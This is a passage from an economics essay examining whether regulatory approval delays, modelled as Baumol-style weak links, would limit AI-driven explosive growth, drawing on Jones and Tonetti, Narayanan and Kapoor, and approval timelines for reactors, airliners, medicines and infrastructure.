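A missing licence also constrains a single product more than the whole economy. A new reactor can't operate without a licence, as if ρ were infinitely negative. But a country without the new reactor can run its old ones longer or build gas plants, and someone who can't buy a new drug can often take an older one. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the licence's value of ρ to everything people buy.

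### Is regulation a sector at all?

The Baumol effect is usually applied to sectors, such as education or live music, that sell something people want. Measured by spending, approval agencies are a tiny sector. Suppose, for illustration, that they account for 0.1% of all spending and that AI makes everything else unlimited while their work stays the same. The formula without movement then gives a 32-fold rise in output at a ρ of −2 and a rise of about 41,000-fold at −0.65. Regulation modeled as a small slow sector therefore hardly limits growth.

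An agency's budget doesn't measure how much the economy depends on its decisions, which is a problem for this calculation. Jones and Tonetti use shares of spending to measure the importance of tasks, and this works because they assume competitive markets, where a scarce task becomes expensive. But approvals don't normally go to the highest bidder. If a year's delay to a power station costs its owner $500 million, the licensing fee may still be $50 million, and the agency's accounts won't include the owner's loss. A shortage of approvals also doesn't automatically attract more reviewers, the way a shortage of barbers attracts more barbers.

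Regulatory approval resembles a critical component more than it resembles a sector, because the output of other sectors has to pass through it. A component can be important even when its price is low. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and Charles Jones recalls in an interview that the seal cost $25 (McDowell 2026). The accident inspired the name of Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, in which one faulty component can ruin a whole product.

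*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Alex Oettl, 2026) describes research as four stages multiplied together: choosing a question, having an idea, working out a design and testing it. For drugs, testing means clinical trials that take more than ten years. Oettl concludes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process.

But multiplying the stages together makes them easier to substitute for each other than his conclusion suggests. If testing ran at half speed, twice as much design work would fully make up for it. Something like this can happen when AI finds better drug candidates and fewer trials fail. But when a regulator can review only ten applications and receives a hundred good ones, more design work doesn't help. Output then depends on whichever is smaller, the number of finished designs or the number of approvals.

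If products and projects can't go ahead without approval, the relevant share of the economy is what people spend on the things that need it, such as new buildings, power stations, aircraft and medicines, rather than what agencies spend. If that share were a quarter, the 25% rows of the table would apply, and output might only double before the approval requirement held it back.

Those rows rest on two assumptions that could make them wrong in opposite directions. The first is that the regulated quarter doesn't improve at all, but AI could help hospitals make better use of approved drugs and help airlines fill more seats on their existing planes. Once a drug is approved, its maker can also produce far more of it without a new trial. The second assumption is that the unregulated three-quarters can grow without limit, but almost everything in it uses electricity and takes place in buildings,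 so a shortage of permits for power stations would hold back far more than the electricity industry.

### What the weak-link economists have measured

Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed recent argument for expecting bottlenecks to slow AI-driven growth. They call essential tasks "weak links" because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a company automates a task when machines become cheaper. Automation raises growth because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that the gap has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year across American private business since 1950.

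One of their calculations comes close to measuring how much growth a rule against automation would prevent. It estimates what would have happened if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth over the next 73 years would have been lost. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by an average of 1.2% a year, so it would have grown by less than 0.2% instead. For carmaking from 1987 to 2017, the loss is at least 57%. Better machines add little to growth if a law keeps them out of the tasks that still limit production.

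The exact percentages deserve little trust. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic". If the tool's figures are twice the true rate of automation, their estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The paper is also marked as a preliminary draft whose numbers may change.

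They also calculate what would happen if AI did certain work infinitely well. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and with their preferred values, unlimited software would raise GDP by at most 2%. If AI did half of all paid labour, which accounts for about a third of the economy, GDP would rise by 19%. These calculations set ρ to about −2.3 and assume that displaced workers don't move to other tasks. If the workers displaced from half of paid labour could do the remaining tasks equally well, GDP would rise by 78%.

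The gap matters because Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do let workers move. In their figures for 2023, people do 19% of tasks. If that share fell to 3% and stayed there, with unlimited machines doing the rest, their equations imply that output per person would rise about 18-fold. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people themselves improve, which they assume is 0.5% a year. So even with permanent weak links, growth could be explosive for several years if the 18-fold rise came quickly enough.

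Growth accelerates slowly in the simulations. When machines keep improving at their historical rate across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if AI can eventually do every task. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a talk the two economists gave in February as predicting possible explosive growth "with a 75-year delay".

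### Where regulation fits among the weak links

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. These tasks are hard for machines, but the law can also require that a person do a task. Jones and Tonetti's equations treat both kinds of task the same way, so a safety case that a human engineer must sign counts as a permanent weak link even if AI could check it perfectly.

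In the Stanford interview, Charles Jones says that the weak links in the current model are always humans, but that land and natural resources could be weak links too. Approval capacity could be another, since, like land, it doesn't grow with investment. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* by Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Better AI alone won't remove any weak links that exist because of a law.

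Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published the essay, adds in his summary that organisational and political change can also be a limiting factor (*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, Conversable Economist, 2026). He expects AI's effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two, but doesn't estimate how much of that would be due to politics.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks within research are. His examples range from cancer drugs to software design.

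These three quantities work much like those in the CES formulas, so a simple calculation can show why the same AI might speed up one field much more than another. Suppose AI becomes unlimited at 90% of the tasks in software research but only 50% of those in drug research, because trials and regulatory reviews take up the rest. With a ρ of −2 and no workers moving between tasks, software research speeds up 3.2-fold and drug research 1.4-fold. Even a far more intelligent AI would speed up neither field further until it could do some of the remaining tasks. Jones's example of a legally required human sign-off, from his exchange with Davidson, is the same kind of bottleneck.

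### Are Baumol effects overrated?

Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks between tasks to restrain GATE's growth rates more than they did. Making tasks much worse substitutes for one another than in the default settings usually did not prevent a large acceleration in growth. They conclude that it is hard to justify great confidence either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

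Part of the dispute is about the value of ρ. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range, −1.2 to −0.14, from a study of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, and say that only values below about −2 would prevent a massive rise in output. Jones and Tonetti use −2.3, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3. They take that figure from a review of many studies, though other recent work they cite estimates it at 0.4 to 0.7. They also argue that all such estimates overstate how well tasks substitute for each other. When wages rise and a company buys a machine to do a worker's task, the data show capital replacing labour, but the company still needs all the same tasks done.

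That argument seems right, so GATE's ρ of −0.65 may be too mild. But the choice of ρ matters less than whether workers can move. With f at 25% and workers free to move, changing ρ from −0.65 to −2.3 cuts the rise in output from 34-fold to about 7-fold, which is still enough for more than seven years of explosive growth. If workers also can't move, output rises only 1.8-fold.

Growth in GATE becomes explosive even when workers can't change jobs, because AI in the model eventually does every task. No slow tasks are then left to take up a growing share of spending, so the Baumol effect disappears. A legal requirement for human approval would keep at least one slow task in the economy for as long as the law lasted. GATE's simulations are therefore good evidence that temporary bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth, but they don't show what a permanent bottleneck would do.

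Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines do everything, so the two sides disagree mostly about when this will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wide gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they think automation will come earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. The post gives 13% as the fastest growth rate for 2040 in Jones's scenarios, while the March 2026 draft of his paper with Tonetti gives just under 10%.

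How much a legal weak link matters also depends on the date. Jones and Tonetti run their simulations with 3% of tasks permanently left to people, and again with none. If machines keep improving at the historical rate for private business, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, because people still do plenty of other work that machines can't yet do. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, leaving that 3% to people prevents income from becoming infinite before 2060. A rule reserving a few tasks for people would therefore make little difference to growth for decades in the slower scenario, but a large difference if the people forecasting explosive growth are right about the speed of AI.

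## What do the authors of “AI as Normal Technology” claim about regulation?

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve, but the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual economic change even if AI improves very fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations need that long to put it to use. They give regulation as one of several reasons for the slow pace, and they mostly approve of regulation.

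"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be "normal" in this sense and still have large effects. The essay sets out a worldview and describes what its authors see as the median outcome. It gives no probabilities and no equation for growth, so it can't be compared directly with the growth models.

### Four stages between the laboratory and the economy

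Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion, the spread of that use, may require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change laws.

Different obstacles slow each stage. Researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Product developers find that a system that does well in tests isn't reliable enough for real work, or that it needs knowledge experienced staff have never written down. Users need time to learn what a product is good for and where it goes wrong, and organisations take even longer to change. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, for a World Bank conference, list safety, laws and norms among the limits on diffusion,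 along with learning curves and organisational change. Regulation can also slow earlier stages, for instance when privacy rules keep hospitals from sharing patient data with AI companies.

The stages form a loop because developers learn from real use what to fix in the next version. Anything that delays use therefore also delays improvement. Steve Newman makes this point central to his commentary *Lab vs. Life* (2025). On his reading, each round of progress has to wait until the previous one is in wide use.

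Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where errors are dangerous. In earlier work, they helped list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the designs behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. They add that regulation often enforces caution, citing the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

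The list shows which methods organisations use, but not how long any regulator took to allow a better one. An insurer might keep an old formula because it is cheap, or because a newer one predicts only slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more research on how long these lags are and what causes them.

### What held back the technologies in their examples

The main example of a dangerous error in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it had partly been "predicting" diagnoses that doctors had already made.

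The tool was unreliable, and no regulator kept it out of hospitals. The title of a 2021 study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite describes it as "widely implemented". The case is therefore better evidence that such tools need independent testing than that approval is slow. The tool's wide use also counts a little against the claim that safety concerns keep AI out of risky work.

Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in a few hours. AlphaZero could play against itself as often as its developers liked, but car developers had to limit how much they expanded each round of road testing because a mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation played "a small but helpful role". Several federal, state and local authorities set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence,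 which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of why it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. In their account, regulators mattered mostly because they could punish poor safety, and a careful company would probably have needed most of those two decades even without regulation.

Electrification involved even less regulation. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. This history supports the claim that diffusion is slow, but it isn't evidence of regulatory delay.

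"AI as Normal Technology" gives its best example of regulatory delay in passing, while discussing arms races. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI accidents resemble nuclear power accidents in that the harm falls on people nearby. In many countries, nuclear accidents produced a backlash that is widely thought to have crippled the industry. Erdil and Besiroglu reject the comparison with nuclear power, but they are considering whether governments can stop their rivals from having AI. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government will restrain uses that endanger its own citizens, which is closer to the situation of a reactor or an aircraft that needs approval.

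Dangerous technologies aren't always restrained, though. Social media companies introduced recommendation algorithms on a huge scale, and regulators were slow to react. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace a harm to a product. This is fairly straightforward after a car crash, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to society.

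### Obstacle or reasonable precaution?

Narayanan and Kapoor see safety regulation mainly as a reasonable response to danger, and they want more of it when new dangerous uses appear. They cite the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls the choice between regulation and diffusion a "false tradeoff" and gives examples of rules that sped up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online commerce. Small drones spread rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. Before then, companies couldn't be sure how the law applied to them, so the delay in making rules had held drones back.

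Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise some kinds of regulation. They object to laws that classify all of insurance as "high-risk", because these treat scanning a form like deciding a claim. They also object to laws that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others, because these discourage companies from trying new kinds of oversight, such as monitoring an AI system and stepping in when something goes wrong. They argue that if a person has to approve every decision, either most of the benefit of automation disappears or the person approves decisions without properly checking them. Instead of the human sign-off that Davidson and Benjamin Jones discussed, they would rely more on audits and monitoring, which take less human time per decision.

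The nuclear example fits badly with the phrase "false tradeoff". If fear of accidents crippled nuclear power, then safety and diffusion conflicted there for decades. A weaker claim, that well-designed rules need not slow diffusion much, would be easier to defend.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to regulation in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They name three steps between a new AI capability and its economic effects: building products, changing how organisations work, and navigating regulation. They argue against licensing AI models or limiting their release, and would prefer governments to invest in defences against misuse. They also say that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have weakened the American government's ability to carry out policy. They make this complaint about preparing for AI's dangers, but it could also apply to a slow licensing authority.

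Little of the data on AI use separates risky uses from routine ones. One exception is an American Medical Association survey of doctors, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Most doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation with preventing irresponsible use. The survey can't show how much each contributes, and its figures are two years old.

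### The argument as a delay

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about regulation is most naturally modeled as a delay that differs from user to user, which spreads AI's effect on output over decades. Whether this prevents explosive growth depends on the effect's eventual size, which they don't estimate. If output rises sixfold, as Davidson guessed for AI without new machines or buildings, and the rise is spread evenly over 30 years, growth is about 6% a year. A hundredfold rise over the same period gives 17%. Growth would average 30% a year for 30 years only if output rose about 2,600-fold.

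An even spread is a simplification, because new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth would be faster in the middle phase. If AI eventually raised output a hundredfold and that phase took 20 years, annual growth could approach 30% in the fastest years.

Only part of this delay is regulatory. As a hypothetical example, suppose a technology needs ten rounds of improvement, each round takes two years, and six months of each round are spent waiting for permission to use the new version. Development takes 20 years, including five years of waiting for permission. Without those waits, it would take 15.

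Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their forecast to a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and say they do not know what comes after it. If diffusion took until 2060, they would have been right, but explosive growth could still begin before Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast period ends in 2100.

### Legal services: a limit on decisions and a share of tasks

The other two translations fit a later paper on one regulated profession, law. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) identify three obstacles to turning more capable AI into cheaper legal services.

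One obstacle is the rules on who may practise law and which kinds of organisation may sell legal services. In a growth model, these rules would keep a share of tasks unautomated. Another is the speed at which people make decisions, since judges have to resolve disputes and lawyers have to understand the contracts they approve. This works like a limit on how many approvals regulators can grant per year, with judges in place of regulators.

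The remaining obstacle is competition between the two sides of a lawsuit, which the usual ways of modelling regulation leave out. When both sides get better tools, they work harder against each other and neither gains. Curl and colleagues give the example of exchanging evidence before a trial. Digital documents were supposed to make this cheaper, but lawyers used the much larger number of documents to burden their opponents. Legal work increased without better results for clients.

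Repealing the licensing rules would therefore leave two of the three obstacles in place. Curl and colleagues survey reforms for each obstacle, including regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which companies may depart from some rules), better case management by judges and wider use of arbitration.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work across the economy to consist increasingly of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. If people kept these tasks permanently, they would be weak links like those in Jones and Tonetti's model. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect this shift in work mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Regulation only reinforces that incentive, so changing the law would make little difference. They also expect people to move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which allows a larger rise in output.

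"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't treat regulation as the kind of slow sector that caps growth in a Baumol model. Narayanan and Kapoor also say little about approving what AI designs. Most of their examples concern rules on using AI itself, though they mention drug trials as a case where AI can't learn faster than society allows people to experiment. Their general argument, that a better AI system can't remove limits outside itself, extends easily to a finished reactor design that needs a licence.

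### Could AI overcome the limits itself?

Newman suggests two ways AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. It could adapt itself to a job, whereas companies had to reorganise around earlier machines. And eager early adopters might outcompete everyone else. These could be startups, countries with little regulation, or companies that disregard the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws.

Newman's point about adaptation answers the electrification example well, because AI could redesign the factory and retrain the staff. AI could also take only days to prepare an application for approval, but it helps much less with long clinical trials or decisions that somebody else has to make. Breaking the rules is also harder where mistakes kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture and that safety was one of the reasons it failed.

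A more radical reply focuses on AI research, which takes place inside companies and needs little outside approval. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, producing systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so improving the systems' design won't remove them. They give the example of air traffic control, an institution that is hard to reform and still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious and enormous costs. This is a useful counterexample to the idea that large gains quickly bring reform, although the gains from explosive growth would be far larger. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely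 to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is strongest for waiting periods fixed by law or biology. It is weaker for obstacles such as building products or reorganising a company, because a much more capable AI could do that work. Building products may already be getting faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response to their essay, reports that the coding tool Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code and that some companies now write very little by hand. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors criticised Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system for about $900, but in the same newsletter post they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. If products take less time to build, the total delay gets shorter, and regulation accounts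 for a larger share of it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects to using electricity as a guide. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and isn't evidence about the technology they are adopting. It adds that earlier technologies helped people think and act, but AI imitates thinking and may eventually replace all human labour. The essay instead compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035.

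Regulatory delay depends on how institutions work, and a planning board won't decide faster because a machine drew the plans. The technologies that spread faster are also mostly consumer products that didn't need years of safety review, so they fit the claim in "AI as Normal Technology" that diffusion is slowest where errors are dangerous. The objection is stronger against the paper's estimate of "decades", because AI might be able to redesign the factories that adopt it and help officials review applications, which electricity could not do.

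## How long do approvals take, and would large gains shorten them?

Regulators publish enough dates to show how long approvals take, but only part of that time is regulatory delay. Companies would spend the rest on testing and design even without approval rules.

### A reactor and an airliner

TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. It applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit in March 2024. The NRC accepted the application in May and finished its safety review in December 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. The NRC issued the permit in March 2026, two years after TerraPower applied.

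TerraPower's own work took longer. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports five years of engineering and a million staff hours. The company did some of this work only because the rules required it. In a statement quoted in Construction Owners' *NRC approves Natrium reactor permit*, TerraPower describes more than four years of work with NRC staff, much of it before the application. An outsider can't tell how many of the million hours went into paperwork rather than the reactor.

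The regulatory delay so far is probably less than two years. TerraPower started building the non-nuclear parts in June 2024, and it may not have been ready to start the nuclear part much earlier than it did. But NucNet reports that the company needs a separate operating licence before it can run the plant. The NRC can review that application during construction, so the review will add to the delay only if it takes longer than construction.

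For aircraft, regulatory review overlaps even more with design and testing. Boeing applied for a certificate for the 787, its most recent all-new airliner, in March 2003. The 787 first flew in December 2009, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in August 2011. Designing and building the first aircraft took nearly seven of those eight years, including more than two years of production problems. Flight testing took another 20 months. The FAA assessed the design and the tests as they went along, so the finished design did not wait years for a decision.

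### Medicines and construction projects

Human trials take up most of the approval time for a new medicine. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut its reviews from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017. But the total time from permission to start human trials to approval stayed at about eight years, because the testing stage grew by about as much as review shrank. The 13.5 years in Hu and colleagues' growth model is longer because it starts at the drug's invention.

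For large construction projects, the best American data are on environmental impact statements. Federal agencies must prepare one before they build, fund or permit a project likely to do significant environmental harm. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The median time from the first public notice to the final statement was 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Some took far longer, including 15 at between 13 and 14 years.

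Full environmental impact statements are for the hardest cases. About 99% of federal environmental reviews take a shorter form, and one of these forms averaged 9.6 months at the Department of Transportation. The times for full statements also include pauses, which the applicant may have caused. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental rules, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of project delays.

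*Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, from ACORE, a trade body for renewable energy companies, notes that the figures leave out time spent on work before the application and on lawsuits after the decision. It also reports that by June 2024, 32% of projects in FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates permits for major infrastructure, had taken more than 4.5 years to complete a statement. Half of these were transmission lines.

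| Product | Regulator's review | Testing | Applicant's own work | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer reactor | 2 years from application to construction permit | No separate figure | About 5 years of engineering, partly during the review | Electricity |
| Boeing 787 | Alongside design and testing | 20 months of flight tests | 6 years 9 months from application to first flight | Passenger travel |
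| New US medicines | Less than 1 year | About 7 years of human trials | Laboratory research before the trials | Consumption |
| Large US projects | 2.2 years (median for 2024) | Site surveys during the review | Design, often during the review | Power lines, mines, roads and other projects |

The longest waits are mostly for products outside the reinvestment loop. New medicines make people more productive by keeping them healthy, but an economy run by digital workers depends less on that. Airliners mainly carry passengers, and existing cargo aircraft can carry chips and machine parts. Reactors, power lines, mines, chip factories and robot plants are part of the loop. For these, the review alone often takes around two years, although many factories on private land need only state and local permits.

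A two-year delay would still slow growth. In the earlier fixed-delay calculation, even an 18-month wait for everything in the loop would lower growth from 35% to 24% a year.

### Does a more valuable technology wait less?

All these figures come from an economy growing by 2% or 3% a year. If AI made each approval worth far more, governments might speed up. Among their open questions, Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulatory delays "follow a power law with respect to the value of relevant technologies". The simplest version would be:

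delay ∝ value^(−k)

If k were 0.5, a technology worth a hundred times as much would be approved in a tenth of the time, so a six-year approval would take about seven months. If k were 0.1, the same approval would still take nearly four years. Erdil and Besiroglu don't estimate k or say whether it is above zero.

The formula also has no minimum delay, but a fixed comment period or a year of monitoring patients would take just as long however valuable the product became.

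### Vaccines in a pandemic

Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that large gains shorten delays. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their vaccine in late July 2020, applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November and received it three weeks later, on 11 December. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

Much of this speedup came from funding. Governments promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so companies could build up production during the trials instead of afterwards. This removed gaps between stages, but the stages still took place.

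The trial itself was quick because the virus was spreading so fast. To show that a vaccine works, researchers have to wait until enough participants fall ill. In the Pfizer trial, 170 had fallen ill by the final analysis, 162 of them in the placebo group, and this took less than four months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

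Even then, the Food and Drug Administration wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half of the participants. It kept this requirement while thousands of people were dying every day.

### Amodei on drugs that work well

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, generalizes from the vaccines in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but thinks much of the delay comes from evaluating drugs that barely work. He expects the whole process to take about a year if AI designs drugs that work very well. He thinks regulators could have approved the vaccines themselves in about two months.

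The statistics support part of this. To detect an average improvement of Δ in a symptom that varies between patients with a standard deviation of σ, a typical trial needs about

16 · (σ/Δ)²

patients in each group. An improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,600 patients per group. If the drug works four times as well, 100 are enough. A company can recruit 100 patients much faster than 1,600, and at far fewer hospitals.

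But a smaller trial isn't necessarily shorter. A drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years needs years of observation, unless the regulator accepts an early sign, such as a change in the blood, as evidence. Checking for side effects also takes many patients, however well the drug works. If none of n patients suffers a side effect, researchers can be 95% sure only that its true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 patients.

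Amodei's argument is also about how well a drug works, which is different from how much it is worth. A pill that slightly delays heart disease in half the population might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and still need a huge, slow trial. His argument is strongest for cures whose effects appear quickly. AI may make these more common, but they would mainly benefit patients.

### Reactor deadlines since 2025

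Reactors are a better test of whether governments hurry approvals inside the loop. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes the first year's results, including the Kemmerer permit and 18 licence renewals, one of which took less than 12 months. The renewals keep existing plants running, so they don't add new electricity.

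The deadlines can explain at most part of the time saved at Kemmerer. The NRC had planned a 27-month review and completed it in 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. About two months of that saving came before the order. In February 2025, the NRC moved its target for the final safety evaluation from August to June 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). TerraPower credits the executive orders for some of the rest, along with a complete application, quick answers to questions, the NRC's staff and an earlier act of Congress. We can't tell from a single application how much each contributed.

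Newer rules go further. Under a rule announced in October 2026, the NRC must finish contested hearings, which opponents of a project can request, within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on their complexity. Such hearings often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), and they will now run alongside the technical review instead of following it. Another rule, which took effect in May, answers 100 of 119 environmental questions about new reactors in advance for any plant that fits certain limits, as the National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) explains.

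These changes should help copies of an approved design more than new designs. A company building the same reactor fifty times would gain more from the changes than an AI system that kept inventing better reactors.

The government has also let some products it considers urgent bypass the normal process. A separate order from May 2025 lets the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC. An official said this would help to power defence facilities and AI data centres, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. A 2024 law, the Building Chips in America Act, had already exempted many subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review. Both measures cover products inside the loop, as we would expect if large gains lead governments to shorten approvals.

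Shorter deadlines don't increase approval capacity, though. The NRC is losing staff faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell warning that the agency has lost its most experienced people. The NRC hopes to make up for some of this by letting applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors.

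Under Executive Order 14300, the US aims to expand its nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050. That is about 5.5% a year, which is modest compared with explosive growth. Even so, it would require about 870 new reactors the size of Kemmerer's, or 36 a year from now on.

### Nuclear power since the 1970s

The longer history of nuclear power suggests that value alone doesn't shorten delays. The oil crises of 1973 and 1979 made nuclear power more valuable to oil-importing countries, but American regulators still added safety requirements, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the 2025 order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

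Those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, waited almost four years for a licence, from 2008 to 2012, and then took more than eleven years to build. The Turkey Point project in Florida waited nearly nine years for its licence, which it received in 2018. That was the last approval of a commercial-scale reactor before Kemmerer, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. Turkey Point's owner hasn't built the project.

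Regulatory delay only partly explains the decline of nuclear power, though the chief executive of Constellation, which runs more American reactors than any other company, calls it the industry's biggest problem. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than companies had expected, interest rates were high, and gas later became cheap. These made a new reactor less valuable to its owner, so companies and governments had less reason to hurry. The decline therefore doesn't rule out a link between a project's value and how fast it is approved. It does show that the value has to be obvious to the people who set the rules, and that one frightening accident can outweigh it.

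Shortening a review can also move the delay to the courts, where it may last longer than the time saved. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favours limited government, reports that federal agencies with quick environmental reviews were 1.4 times as likely to face lawsuits over them as other agencies. It also finds that longer preparation is associated with more victories in court. The agencies do different kinds of work, so review speed may not explain these differences.

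### When faster growth justifies slower adoption

The examples so far concern what governments do. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study what governments should do when a powerful new technology might turn out to be dangerous. They find that faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

The model economy has many sectors, and each can use either an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will one day cause a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage each year. Some can switch back to the old technology, but others must keep the new one permanently.

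Nobody knows at the start whether the flaw exists, but people learn by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a flaw is 20% at first, and if there is one, it takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

In slightly simplified notation, a sector should switch when:

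N − O > p · h · s · [O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1) · N/(r − g_N)]

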